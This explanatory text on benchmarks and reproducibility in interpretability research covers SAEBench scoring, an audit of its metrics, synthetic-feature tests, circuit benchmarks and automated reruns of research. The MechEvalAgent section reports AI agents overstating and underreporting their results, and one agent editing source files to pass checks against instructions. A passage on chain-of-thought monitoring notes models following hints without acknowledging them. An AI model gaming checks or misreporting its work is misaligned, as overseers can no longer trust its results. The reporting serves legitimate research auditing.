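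SAEBench is a shared program that runs eight evaluations on any SAE. To provide a first set of results, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. They used dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and aimed for six levels of sparsity, from 20 to 640 active latents. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

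The types included ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens. Another type was the Matryoshka SAE, named after nesting dolls. Its first few thousand latents have to reconstruct the activations by themselves, as do progressively larger sets, up to the whole dictionary. This pushes general concepts such as "mammal" into the early latents, which have to represent them even when a later latent represents a more specific concept.

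### How each evaluation produces a score

SAEBench's eight evaluations include loss recovered, absorption and unlearning. Loss recovered measures how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activations. A score of 0 is as bad as setting the activations to zero, and 1 is as good as leaving them unchanged. The absorption score measures whether latents that should respond to a word's first letter fail to do so for some words. The unlearning score measures whether suppressing latents can make a model fail questions about dangerous biology without harming its answers on other subjects.

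Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept. For each of 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a text is in French, the program finds the k latents whose average activation differs most between the two groups of texts. It trains a classifier on those latents alone and reports the classifier's accuracy on new texts. Karvonen and colleagues tried k = 1, 2 and 5 and focused on k = 1.

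Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether removing some latents can remove a bias. Suppose a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women. It may partly rely on gender. The program finds the latents most closely tied to gender, sets a chosen number of them to zero, and tests the classifier on a balanced set of people. The score is

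SCR = (accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (unbiased accuracy − biased accuracy),

where the unbiased accuracy comes from a classifier trained to recognise the profession directly. If the three accuracies are 80%, 70% and 95%, the score is 0.10/0.25 = 0.40.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends this idea to several classes and needs no biased data. The program trains one probe for each profession, then removes the latents most important to one of them, such as the "dentist" probe. If that probe loses 20 percentage points of accuracy and the others lose 2 on average, the score for dentists is 0.18. The TPP score is the average over all classes. Both SCR and TPP depend on how many latents the program removes, so SAEBench reports scores for several numbers of removed latents, up to 500.

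For automated interpretation, a language model writes a description of a latent from texts that activate it. A language model then uses the description to predict which of 14 new passages activate the latent, where four do and ten are chosen at random. A model that always answered "no" would be right on 10 of the 14, or about 71%, if none of the random passages happened to activate the latent. A score of 0.80 is only about 0.09 above that baseline.

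RAVEL is an editing test like the one Korznikov and colleagues used, in which copying latent values from one city to another should change one fact and leave the others unchanged. The cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, the isolation score measures how often the other facts stay the same, and the disentanglement score is the average of the two. A supervised method that learned its own directions reached 0.87, a realistic ceiling.

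### What the first comparison found

With between 40 and 200 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight evaluations (absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP). But they reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with the same number of active latents.

Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and the automatic descriptions. But absorption worsened with size in every type of SAE, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR fell in most of the other types. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries split concepts into fragments, so removing a fixed number of latents leaves more of the concept behind. Having 50 to 150 active latents was a reasonable compromise, though no number was best for everything.

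The Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia 160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because the small model represents concepts such as professions less well. That is plausible, but it also means the ranking of SAE designs can depend on the model.

The study has little repetition. Seven types, three dictionary sizes, six sparsity levels and two models make 252 combinations, so "over 200" SAEs amounts to about one per combination. Karvonen and colleagues advise comparing designs across a range of sparsity levels to see whether one leads consistently. This partly makes up for the lack of repeated runs with different seeds. If two designs were equally good and the six comparisons were independent, the chance that one particular design would lead at all six levels would be 1 in 64. Comparing across levels also prevents a common mistake. Many scores rise or fall with the number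 of active latents, so a design tested at one level may lead only because it uses more of them.

On SCR and absorption, the Matryoshka SAEs led by 30% to 40%, a much larger gap than most new designs produce. Smaller gaps can't be interpreted without measuring the noise in the scores.

### Scoring one SAE five times

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, by David Chanin, who also helped build SAEBench, audits six of SAEBench's evaluations. One of the six, sae-probes, is a newer version of sparse probing added to SAEBench after publication. It uses 113 datasets, while the original uses five.

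Chanin took one public SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and ran each evaluation on it with five random seeds. The SAE never changed, so any difference between an evaluation's five scores is noise from the evaluation, such as the sampling of texts or the training of probes. In the table, the number after SCR and TPP is the number of latents removed.

| Score | Mean | CV | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
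|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 2.8% | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.021 | 0.083 |
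| TPP, 500 | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column gives the smallest gap that would count as a real difference between two SAEs, each scored once. If a score has a standard deviation of σ across seeds, the difference between two independent scores has a variance of 2σ². Chanin had to estimate σ from five runs, which calls for a t multiplier with four degrees of freedom, 2.776. The minimum reliable difference is therefore

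2.776 × √2 × s = 2.776 × 1.414 × s ≈ 3.93s,

where s is the estimated standard deviation. TPP with 500 latents has an s of 0.010, so two SAEs have to differ by 0.039. On this metric, a paper that reports an improvement from 0.345 to 0.370 after one evaluation of each SAE has not shown that they differ.

Repeating the evaluation with S seeds per SAE lowers the threshold to t × s × √(2/S), where t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This is 2.27s for three seeds and 1.46s for five. Chanin gives about 1.6s and 1.0s, which do not follow from the formula and would produce too many false positives. Five seeds would reduce the threshold for TPP from 0.039 to about 0.015.

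An average close to zero inflates the CV, as it does for weak edges in a circuit. TPP has a CV eight times higher with 50 latents than with 500, but its standard deviation only doubles. The minimum reliable difference avoids this problem because it is in the same units as the scores being compared.

An average can also hide noise in the scores it combines. Across seeds, RAVEL's cause and isolation scores had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but the standard deviation of their average was only 0.001. This can happen only if one score rose by almost as much as the other fell. The runs apparently differed slightly in how they balanced changing the target fact against preserving the others. Someone who reports only the cause score could mistake a shift in that balance for a better SAE.

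These thresholds can't safely be applied to other SAEs. Chanin repeated the exercise on three more and describes the noise as varying by up to about a factor of two, but it varied much more for some scores. For example, the standard deviation of SCR with 500 latents was 0.007 on an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.060 on one for GPT-2 small. It is safer to rerun the evaluation on the SAEs being compared and calculate s from those runs.

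Even a gap well above the threshold shows only that this particular SAE A would probably outscore this particular SAE B if someone ran the evaluation again. To conclude that design A is better than design B, we would also need to know how much the scores change when each design is retrained, which this experiment did not measure.

### Following the scores through training

An SAE's reconstruction improves as it trains, so a measure of overall quality should improve too. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them 28 times during training. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka, with 50 or 100 active latents. Scores for reconstruction, sae-probes, ordinary sparse probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL disentanglement rose in all four SAEs.

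TPP rose when the program removed 10 latents or fewer, but fell in all four SAEs when it removed 50 or more. SCR fell at most settings for the BatchTopK SAEs. With 10 latents removed, it dropped by 0.065 per billion tokens in one and 0.033 in the other. Someone using the score to decide when to stop training would have stopped far too early or concluded that training was doing harm.

A metric may be right even if its scores decline. Longer training might improve reconstruction while splitting concepts into smaller pieces, as Karvonen and colleagues suspect larger dictionaries do. The lower SCR and TPP scores would then reflect a real drawback. Settling the question requires SAEs whose quality is known from another source.

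The same four SAEs show how well each metric separates designs that differ a lot. Chanin divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the typical fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next, after removing the overall trend. A ratio of 1 means that two designs differ about as much as two checkpoints of the same SAE. The ratio was 14 for reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for the sae-probes scores, 1.8 for automated interpretation, and 1.0 for RAVEL's cause score.

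Most published improvements are smaller than the gap between BatchTopK and Matryoshka. For a harder test, Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka design that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. Each version had three training seeds. Each score therefore varied with the version, the training seed and the checkpoint.

The audit treats a metric as informative if the version accounted for more than 20% of that variation. In simulations of pure noise, fewer than one metric in a thousand passed. Only 7 of the 34 scores did: four measures of reconstruction and dictionary use, sae-probes with 1 and 5 latents, and RAVEL disentanglement. For nine scores, including SCR with 10 latents removed, each training seed gave a different winner. (If winners were random, this would happen for about 13 of the 34, so that count adds no evidence.)

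Even seven may be too many. The simulation treated every score as independent, but checkpoints from one training run share that run's luck. If the training seed were the only source of variation, the averages for the four versions would still differ, because each averages only three seeds. Their variance would be a third of the variance between seeds, and the version's share would come to about

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.25,

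which is already above the 20% cutoff.

A fairer test compares the variation between versions with the variation between seeds. For RAVEL disentanglement, the shares were 0.25 and 0.26, which gives an F statistic of 3 × 0.25/0.26 = 2.9. This is below the 4.07 needed for significance at the 5% level with four versions and three seeds. The F statistics for the two sae-probes scores are about 10 and 8, well above that threshold.

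TPP with 500 latents removed would also pass this test, since it ranked the four versions in nearly the same order for every seed. But it is one of the scores that fell during training, so a metric can rank SAEs consistently by something other than quality.

### Synthetic data with known features

Nobody has a list of the features a language model really uses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, get around this by generating artificial activations from a list they made up. The standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and each activation is a sum

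a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b,

where the d's are the feature directions, b is a fixed offset and most of the c's are zero. About 34 features are active at once.

Several details imitate language. A few features are common and most are rare, as with words, and some tend to occur together. About two thirds of the features are arranged in trees. A feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent, "dog", is active, and "dog" and "bird", which share a parent, cannot both be active. The SAE receives only sums of the feature directions and has to recover the individual directions.

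Two scores measure how well it does. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average cosine similarity between latents and true features, paired one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm. F1 measures whether each latent is active at the right times. It combines precision P, the share of a latent's activations that are correct, and recall R, the share of the feature's occurrences that it catches:

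F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents each, using five seeds at every sparsity level. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, with an F1 of about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time and subtract each from what remains, had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. When they squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, the matching-pursuit SAEs' reconstruction improved further while their MCC and F1 fell, because these SAEs were fitting accidental overlaps between features instead of learning the features.

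Supervised probes trained on the same data reached an F1 of 0.974, so the activations contain the information that the SAEs miss. But the comparison favours the probes, because they learned from the correct answers and used an activation threshold tuned for each feature, while an SAE latent counted as active at any value above zero.

Chanin's audit used this dataset to test the SAEBench scores. It compared how 35 SAEs ranked on imitation versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP with how they ranked on MCC and F1. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

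| Score | Latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

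A combined feature is a concept that spans several true features, such as "capital L or lower-case l". The audit counts a metric as valid if it tracks either MCC or F1, which is lenient because a metric can qualify in two ways. Sparse probing passes, but its scores saturate. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE recognised single features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

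TPP with 10 latents removed had no relationship with MCC and a negative relationship with F1. Its correlation with MCC was higher when it tested features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, which suggests that it measures something other than how well the SAEs learned the other features.

With 10 latents removed, SCR correlated with MCC about as well as sparse probing did on single features, but the correlation changed sign when more latents were removed. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true directions and activations, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs beat it on SCR with 10 latents removed. This is a more serious problem than a low correlation, because no trained SAE can be better than the perfect one. It also weakens the case that a fall in SCR during training reflects real damage to the SAE.

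The audit also reports that SCR's correlation with MCC changed from 0.90 to −0.10 between variants of the dataset. This is weak evidence of fragility because each correlation comes from only five SAEs, and the approximate 95% intervals (0.1 to 1.0 and −0.9 to 0.9) overlap substantially.

*What synthetic data can establish.* Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. Features in this dataset are directions, as SAE designers assume, so a design that cannot find them is unlikely to work on a language model. Success is weaker evidence, because a real model may have features that are not single directions, or structure that nobody has thought to simulate. The researchers also had to guess how many features to include, how often each should occur and how strongly they should overlap.

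Those guesses can change which design scores best. When the strength of each feature varied much more from one activation to the next, the ordinary ReLU SAE had the best MCC, ahead of Matryoshka. A poor result is therefore less conclusive than the idea of a lower bound implies, since the same design might do well under different guesses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the synthetic data to develop and diagnose designs, then testing the promising ones on language models.

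### Which scores to keep

Chanin's audit advises against using SCR and TPP, and against reporting RAVEL's cause and isolation scores separately. It recommends reconstruction measures, sae-probes, ordinary sparse probing, RAVEL disentanglement and automated interpretation. The evidence against TPP is strong because TPP failed on both real and synthetic data. Older SCR results with 10 or 20 latents removed may still be somewhat informative, but not enough to choose between two designs.

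The sae-probes variant did best overall. It has two advantages over ordinary sparse probing. It averages over 113 datasets, so the peculiarities of any one dataset affect the result less. It also chooses the strength of each probe's penalty by cross-validation (trying several strengths on held-out parts of the training data), so a badly chosen setting is less likely to distort the score. The audit did not test the two changes separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

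The synthetic test covered ordinary sparse probing but not sae-probes, so the evidence that sae-probes scores track autoencoder quality is indirect. The audit could not check automated interpretation or RAVEL against known features because they need real text or a real model.

Several of the recommended scores also don't depend on the SAE's decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE, so that each latent added the wrong direction to the reconstruction.

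| SAE | sae-probes, k = 5 | Automated interpretation | RAVEL disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Trained, with shuffled decoder | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights, same sparsity | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Probing and automated interpretation use only the latents' activations, which the shuffle leaves unchanged, so they cannot detect a useless decoder. A comparison therefore needs at least one measure that can, such as reconstruction or RAVEL. The last row gives a baseline from an SAE with random weights. A score of 0.75 on these sae-probes tasks is barely higher than the random SAE's. The random SAE's score for automated interpretation is also close to the 71% that a judge would get by always answering "no".

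The main result of the original comparison still holds without SCR and TPP, because Matryoshka SAEs also led on absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL, and later on the synthetic features. But most comparisons between SAEs involve smaller differences. In the test of four similar Matryoshka versions, the average rank correlation between metrics was only 0.08, so the version that looked best depended mostly on the metric the researcher chose.

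All these scores compare SAEs with each other, so even the top-ranked SAE can do worse than a simpler method. In the work behind sae-probes, probes on SAE latents did worse than plain logistic regression on the model's own activations.

### A benchmark for circuits

*MIB* (2025) presents the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the counterpart to SAEBench for circuits. One track scores methods that search for circuits, and the other scores methods that locate a particular variable, such as a city's country, in a model's activations. In the second track, SAE latents did no better than ordinary neurons.

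The benchmark standardizes several choices that make circuit studies hard to compare. Every method gets the same counterfactual inputs, and the tasks include indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers can develop methods on public data, but the leaderboard scores them on private prompts. For indirect object identification, the private prompts contain names and objects that are not in the public data.

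Researchers submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, because any single size would be arbitrary. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1. A higher CPR and a lower CMD are better.

CPR and CMD can rank methods differently, because a circuit may outperform the full model by leaving out components that push its output towards the wrong answer. Suppose method A's circuits have faithfulness of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 at three equally weighted sizes, and method B's have 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. B has the higher CPR, 1.6 against 0.9, but A reproduces the model far better, with a CMD of 0.1 against 0.6.

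*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) examined Matryoshka Attribution, a recent method that leads on CPR, and found that most of its lead on MIB came from faithfulness scores above 1. A researcher who wants to explain how the model works should report CMD, while CPR suits someone looking for components that help with the task.

In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe a competition on the benchmark in which four teams submitted ten methods. One team resampled the training prompts with the bootstrap and discarded edges whose scores changed sign between resamples. Its method achieved some of the best CMD scores, but it also changed how edges were selected in two other ways, so the bootstrap may not be the reason for those scores.

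The gaps between the leading methods were often tiny. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, most CMD scores were 0.02 or 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. The tables include no uncertainty intervals. The private test set for multiple-choice questions has only 50 prompts. On that task, the bootstrap team's circuits for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.45, compared with 0.13 for one of the standard methods. Readers cannot tell how much of this gap would persist on other prompts.

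Researchers continued to use the benchmark in 2026, though not always in full. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) averages its own CMD scores over three seeds and copies the scores of older methods from the original paper. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) takes the prompts for two tasks from MIB and generates its own for a third.

### For and against a shared suite

With a shared suite, researchers don't have to rerun every earlier method, and their results are easier to compare. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, notes that changing how one disables the rest of the model can reverse the ranking of search methods. Because each team hard-codes its own choice, scores from different papers cannot be compared. Shared code also lets outsiders check published numbers. Chanin reran SAEBench on a public SAE, and eight of nine scores were within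 about 0.01 of the published ones. The exception was SCR with 500 latents removed, one of the noisiest scores.

The audit was possible only because many people used the same program. If every team had written its own version of TPP, the flaw would have been much harder to find.

But papers that share an evaluation program also share its mistakes. If ten papers choose designs by a score that falls as SAEs improve, their agreement is not ten independent pieces of evidence. SAEBench's main results and most of the audit also concern layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, so designers could end up producing SAEs that suit only that layer. Running a few evaluations on another model takes little extra work and helps guard against this.

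Researchers may also tune their designs to the score without intending to cheat. Someone who tries 20 settings and keeps the one with the best sae-probes result has partly selected for luck. MIB's private prompts make such tuning harder. SAEBench's evaluations are public, so researchers need to set aside some datasets themselves, choose settings on the rest, and report results on the ones they set aside.

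Having many metrics creates a similar temptation, because an author with 34 scores can nearly always find a few that favour the new design. Averaging the scores into one number would not help. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the metrics differ in scale and noise, so any weighting would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs that readers need to see.

These risks call for careful reporting and occasional audits, but they are not good reasons to return to private evaluations, which can have the same flaws where fewer people can notice them.

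### Reporting a SAEBench comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a new design, A, beats an existing design, B. The researcher chooses sae-probes with k = 1 as the main metric before seeing any results and trains each design with three seeds. These are invented scores for SAEs with 80 active latents.

| Design | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.770 | 0.774 | 0.778 | 0.774 |
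| B | 0.762 | 0.765 | 0.771 | 0.766 |

The gap of 0.008 is twice the minimum reliable difference of 0.004 in the audit's table. If the researcher had trained one SAE of each design and seen this gap, it would have looked conclusive. But the scores vary across training seeds with a pooled standard deviation of 0.0043, so the half-width of the 95% interval for the gap is

2.776 × 0.0043 × √(2/3) ≈ 0.010.

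The interval runs from −0.002 to 0.018, which includes zero. The three autoencoders of design A did better on average than the three of design B, but the experiment doesn't establish that design A is better. An experiment with more seeds might establish that.

The researcher then repeats the comparison at several sparsity levels between 20 and 200 active latents, using the same training data and dictionary size for both designs. Three levels would require 18 SAEs. Training them would take about 54 hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, at the audit's rate of about three hours per SAE for 300 million tokens. Evaluation would add up to two hours per SAE.

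The report should include:

- the score of every SAE, with the number of training seeds and evaluation seeds stated separately
- the gap between designs at each sparsity level, with an interval based on the training seeds
- reconstruction, along with RAVEL disentanglement if the model supports it, to check the decoder
- the same scores for an SAE with random weights and the same sparsity
- every other metric the researcher ran, including those that favoured design B
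- the version of SAEBench and any settings that differ from its defaults.

Seemingly minor settings can matter. In one synthetic test, raising the probe-training batch size from 16 to 64 lowered SCR's correlation with MCC from 0.79 to 0.54.

If the paper also names individual latents, it needs a separate check of whether they recur across training seeds, because none of these scores measures that.

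## Documenting the experiment and having it rerun

Anyone can check a SAEBench score by downloading the benchmark and running it on the same SAE. Most patching and circuit studies use code written for a single paper, so whether outsiders can check them depends on what the researchers saved. A link to the code is rarely enough, because the code may draw new prompts each time it runs, leave a seed unset or include only the settings that worked.

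### What to keep

| Item | What to save in a circuit study | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Every script behind a figure or table, at a fixed version | Whether the calculation matches its description |
| Prompts | The sentences themselves, each labelled with its template | How many independent units there are |
| Counterfactual inputs | The altered sentence paired with each original | Which difference the patch measured |
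| Seeds | Separate seeds for sampling, searching and training | Which source of variation a repeat covers |
| Settings tried | All of them, including those abandoned, with their results | How much selection lies behind the headline |
| Exclusions | The rule and the excluded sentences | Whether the result depends on leaving them out |
| Raw scores | One row per sentence for each head or edge | The interval, or the result with a different average |
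| Fitted objects | SAE weights, probe directions, the list of edges | The claim itself, without repeating the training or search |
| Software and hardware | Library versions, model revision, number format, processor | Why a rerun gives different figures |

Researchers can easily publish raw scores, since the scores for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 sentences take up about half a megabyte. A reader could use these scores and the template labels to calculate a clustered standard error that the paper left out. Researchers have to log abandoned settings as they go, even if they also registered a plan, because nobody can reconstruct the list afterwards.

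*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* is a good model for record keeping. The researchers saved the result of every intervention and used a single script to generate all the tables and figures from the saved results. Each saved run records its settings, model revision, software versions and file hashes. An appendix lists what changed between the first and second versions of the paper.

### The same seed on another processor

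The same study shows why researchers should record their hardware. The researchers planted extra pathways in language models. These pathways stay inactive on the test prompts but can activate when an intervention pushes the model into an unusual state. The researchers therefore knew which successful interventions had worked through a planted pathway, and scored several methods for detecting them. The score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen success of this kind above a randomly chosen genuine success, so guessing gives 0.5.

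They then reran one GPT-2 small experiment on another graphics processor with the same code, settings and seed.

| Result | Original processor | Second processor |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a detection method from earlier work | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Score of the study's main new method | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Successful interventions | 1,024 | 853 |
| Successes through a planted pathway | 246 | 66 |

The earlier method was no better than guessing on the second processor. Rounding errors in the scoring could hardly cause a change of 0.21. The counts in the last two rows fit the paper's explanation that the optimiser had found different directions, so the researchers were scoring different interventions. If they publish the directions from the first run, another team can load them and check the scoring separately from the search.

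This is one experiment on two processors, so it is unclear how typical a shift of 0.21 is. The researchers therefore report only averages over many configurations. That works well for the larger models, whose averages each cover up to 24 configurations, because a shift of 0.21 in one of 24 would move the average by only about 0.01. The averages for GPT-2 small cover at most five, and the same shift in one of five would move the average by about 0.04.

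Software settings that force repeatable calculations can make two runs on one machine agree, but they don't guarantee agreement between machines. A researcher with access to a second type of processor can rerun the main experiment on it and report both results.

### A model report

Suppose a paper's headline claim is, "We found a 24-edge circuit that explains 87% of GPT-2 small's behaviour on indirect object identification." A reader can't tell which sentences the 87% was measured on, how many circuits the researchers tried, or whether another search would return the same edges. A fuller report of the same experiment takes less than half a page.

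| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the released GPT-2 small, a 24-edge circuit reproduces 81% of the change in logit difference between original and altered sentences (95% interval 76% to 86%, from resampling whole templates). We tested one training run of the model. |
| Sample | We searched for the circuit on 20 templates and tested it on 40 new ones, with 25 sets of names each. The altered sentences use three unrelated names. |
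| Exclusions | We left out 60 of the 1,000 test sentences because the full model preferred the wrong name. Including them gives 79%. |
| Settings | We tried 12 combinations of counterfactual input, metric and averaging rule. They scored 52% to 87% on the search sentences, and we kept the best. |
| Stability | We repeated the search on 100 bootstrap samples of the templates. The mean Jaccard index was 0.58. Fifteen edges appeared in at least 90 of the circuits, and five appeared in fewer than half. A second type of processor changed one edge. |
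| Baseline | None of 200 random circuits with 240 edges scored above 35%. |
| Failures | Four of the 40 test templates scored below 50%. All four are passive sentences, such as "a drink was given by John to". |
| Files | The repository contains the prompts, a score for every sentence, all 100 circuits and a script that recreates each figure. |

The headline's 87% came from the best of 12 attempts, scored on the same sentences used to choose it, so the 81% on new templates is the better estimate. The stability row shows which edges are stable enough to interpret. An explanation that relies on one of the five unstable edges is weak, and the low overlap with other searches matters less for an explanation based on the 15 edges that recur.

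The failures suggest a narrower claim about active sentences. Because the researchers noticed the pattern in the test data, they would need new sentences to confirm it. If they also want to call the circuit the cause of the behaviour, they have to state the assumptions behind that claim.

### Rerunning 30 pieces of research

*The Story is Not the Science* presents MechEvalAgent, a system that reads a piece of interpretability research and reruns it. The system is built on the coding assistant Claude Code. Its developers tested it on 30 research outputs. AI agents had produced 20 of them, half by repeating known studies, such as the one on the indirect-object circuit, and half by investigating open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories from human researchers.

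MechEvalAgent divides the evaluation among several agents, each with a checklist of yes-or-no items. They run the code block by block and check whether the conclusions match the recorded results. One agent tries to reproduce the results from the plan and code without seeing the original report, and its figures must be within 5% of the originals. Another gets up to three attempts to confirm the finding on a new model or new data.

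More than 90% of the outputs failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence. Three of the paper's authors assessed the same outputs by hand, with one person per output. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 problems they found and reported 51 more. (Averages in the appendix imply about 137 extra problems, so the count depends on how one tallies them.)

Some of these problems were serious. An AI agent studying indirect object identification wrote that its results "strongly" supported the proposed circuit, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the full model's logit difference, so it scored the wrong name slightly higher than the correct one. A human-written repository on removing concepts from models lacked the code for two sets of experiments in the paper, and another contained a notebook that would not open.

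In a study of how a model completes acronyms, the AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's logits and the full model's, but the rerun gave 0.72. MechEvalAgent flagged the difference, which the human assessor had missed. MechEvalAgent's developers traced the difference to a line of code that used only the first 20 examples, which the report had not mentioned. If the correlation was calculated across those 20 examples, its 95% interval would run from about 0.31 to 0.85. The two figures would then be compatible, and the fault would be that the report didn't disclose the sample size.

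A fixed tolerance of 5% does not account for this kind of variation. The rerun on a second processor would have failed under it, because the result fell from 0.72 to 0.51 even though the code was unchanged. A better tolerance would be based on the spread of results over repeated runs.

Two thirds of the outputs came from AI agents and the human repositories were not a random sample, so the 90% is not a failure rate for published papers. The scoring was also strict, because the developers ran each evaluation three times and counted a check as failed if it failed in any run. If an output had a 95% chance of passing each of ten checks in each run, independently, it would still fail at least one check 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, of the time. MechEvalAgent's runs usually agreed with each other, so the strict scoring raised the failure rate by less than in this example.

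Some of the reproducibility checks also have little to do with whether a result can be reproduced. One fails any output that repeats a block of code unnecessarily, and humans agreed with MechEvalAgent on this check in only 30% to 40% of cases. An error in one block may also count as a failure even if the next block fixes it.

The human assessors rated MechEvalAgent's explanations above 4.7 out of 5, but they were all authors of the paper and had designed the system. Since only one person assessed each output, the study can't show how often two humans would have agreed.

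According to the appendix, the human repositories passed 78.9% of checks on average, compared with 75.0% for the AI agents' repeats of known studies and 75.7% for their open-ended work. More than 90% of the 30 repositories, which means at least 28, failed some reproducibility check, so at least eight of the ten human repositories must have failed one.

The human and AI outputs differed most clearly in statistical reporting. Six of the ten human repositories passed the check for error bars, confidence intervals or tests on the main claims, while all 20 AI outputs failed it. The 24 outputs that failed were the only ones to fail on coherence (80% of the total), so the six that passed this check also passed the other coherence checks. The 95% interval for the human pass rate is wide, at 31% to 83%, and doesn't account for how the developers chose the repositories.

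The developers also tried versions of the system that could read the report, or the report and code, but not run anything. Agreement with the human assessors fell from above 80% to about 45%, and these versions marked far too many outputs as failing. In early runs, the full system sometimes edited the source files to make a check pass, despite instructions not to. It is safer to give such a tool a copy of the files and compare it with the originals afterwards.

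### Checking papers after publication

Many useful checks happen after a paper appears, when peer review is usually over. Lan and colleagues describe one from an online discussion of the original indirect-object circuit. A researcher tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a method that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies the swap should not matter. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, much less than expected from its faithfulness score. The researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Readers of the paper would learn of this result only if they found the discussion.

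Lan and colleagues propose an online platform that would support continuous reviewing, in which people can comment on a result or revise it at any time. It would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If someone found a bug in a program for measuring faithfulness, the platform would warn researchers following a claim that relied on that program. Users could also propose guidelines, attach experiments for and against them, and revise them as evidence came in.

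This platform does not exist yet, and Lan and colleagues say they still need to find users for it. Checking other people's work takes time and earns little credit. Lan and colleagues hope that public profiles listing each person's reviews and replications would bring more credit, as profiles on the code-sharing site GitHub do for programmers. Whether they would depends on employers and universities coming to value such a record.

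Paying people to replicate papers is more direct. Second Look Research, an organisation that produces open replications of interpretability and other AI safety research, runs a fellowship for this purpose. One of its projects, Dhoot's *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested an earlier finding about models' written reasoning. Researchers had put hints in questions for Google's Gemini models and found that the hints the models followed without acknowledging them were mostly simple ones. Dhoot found the same pattern in 11 models from six families. The replication concerns what models write, not their internal mechanisms, but it shows how a finding from one company's models can gain wider support.

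*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, apparently the plan behind the fellowship, recommends rewriting the code from the original paper's description before looking for weaknesses. This can expose missing details and bugs that rerunning the original code would repeat. If the team can't reproduce the result, it contacts the original researchers, because the mistake may be in the replication. If they still disagree, the team publishes the researchers' comment with its own findings.

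The plan also warns that a team assigned to find bad papers will find them. One reader of an online post about replication offered $250 for a good-faith attempt on an unnamed paper and another $250 if the paper failed to replicate. The second payment would reward a failed replication, though a replicator should be neutral about the result. Choosing papers creates a similar bias. The plan favours influential papers, but also those that seem unlikely to replicate, so their failure rate would probably be higher than the field's.

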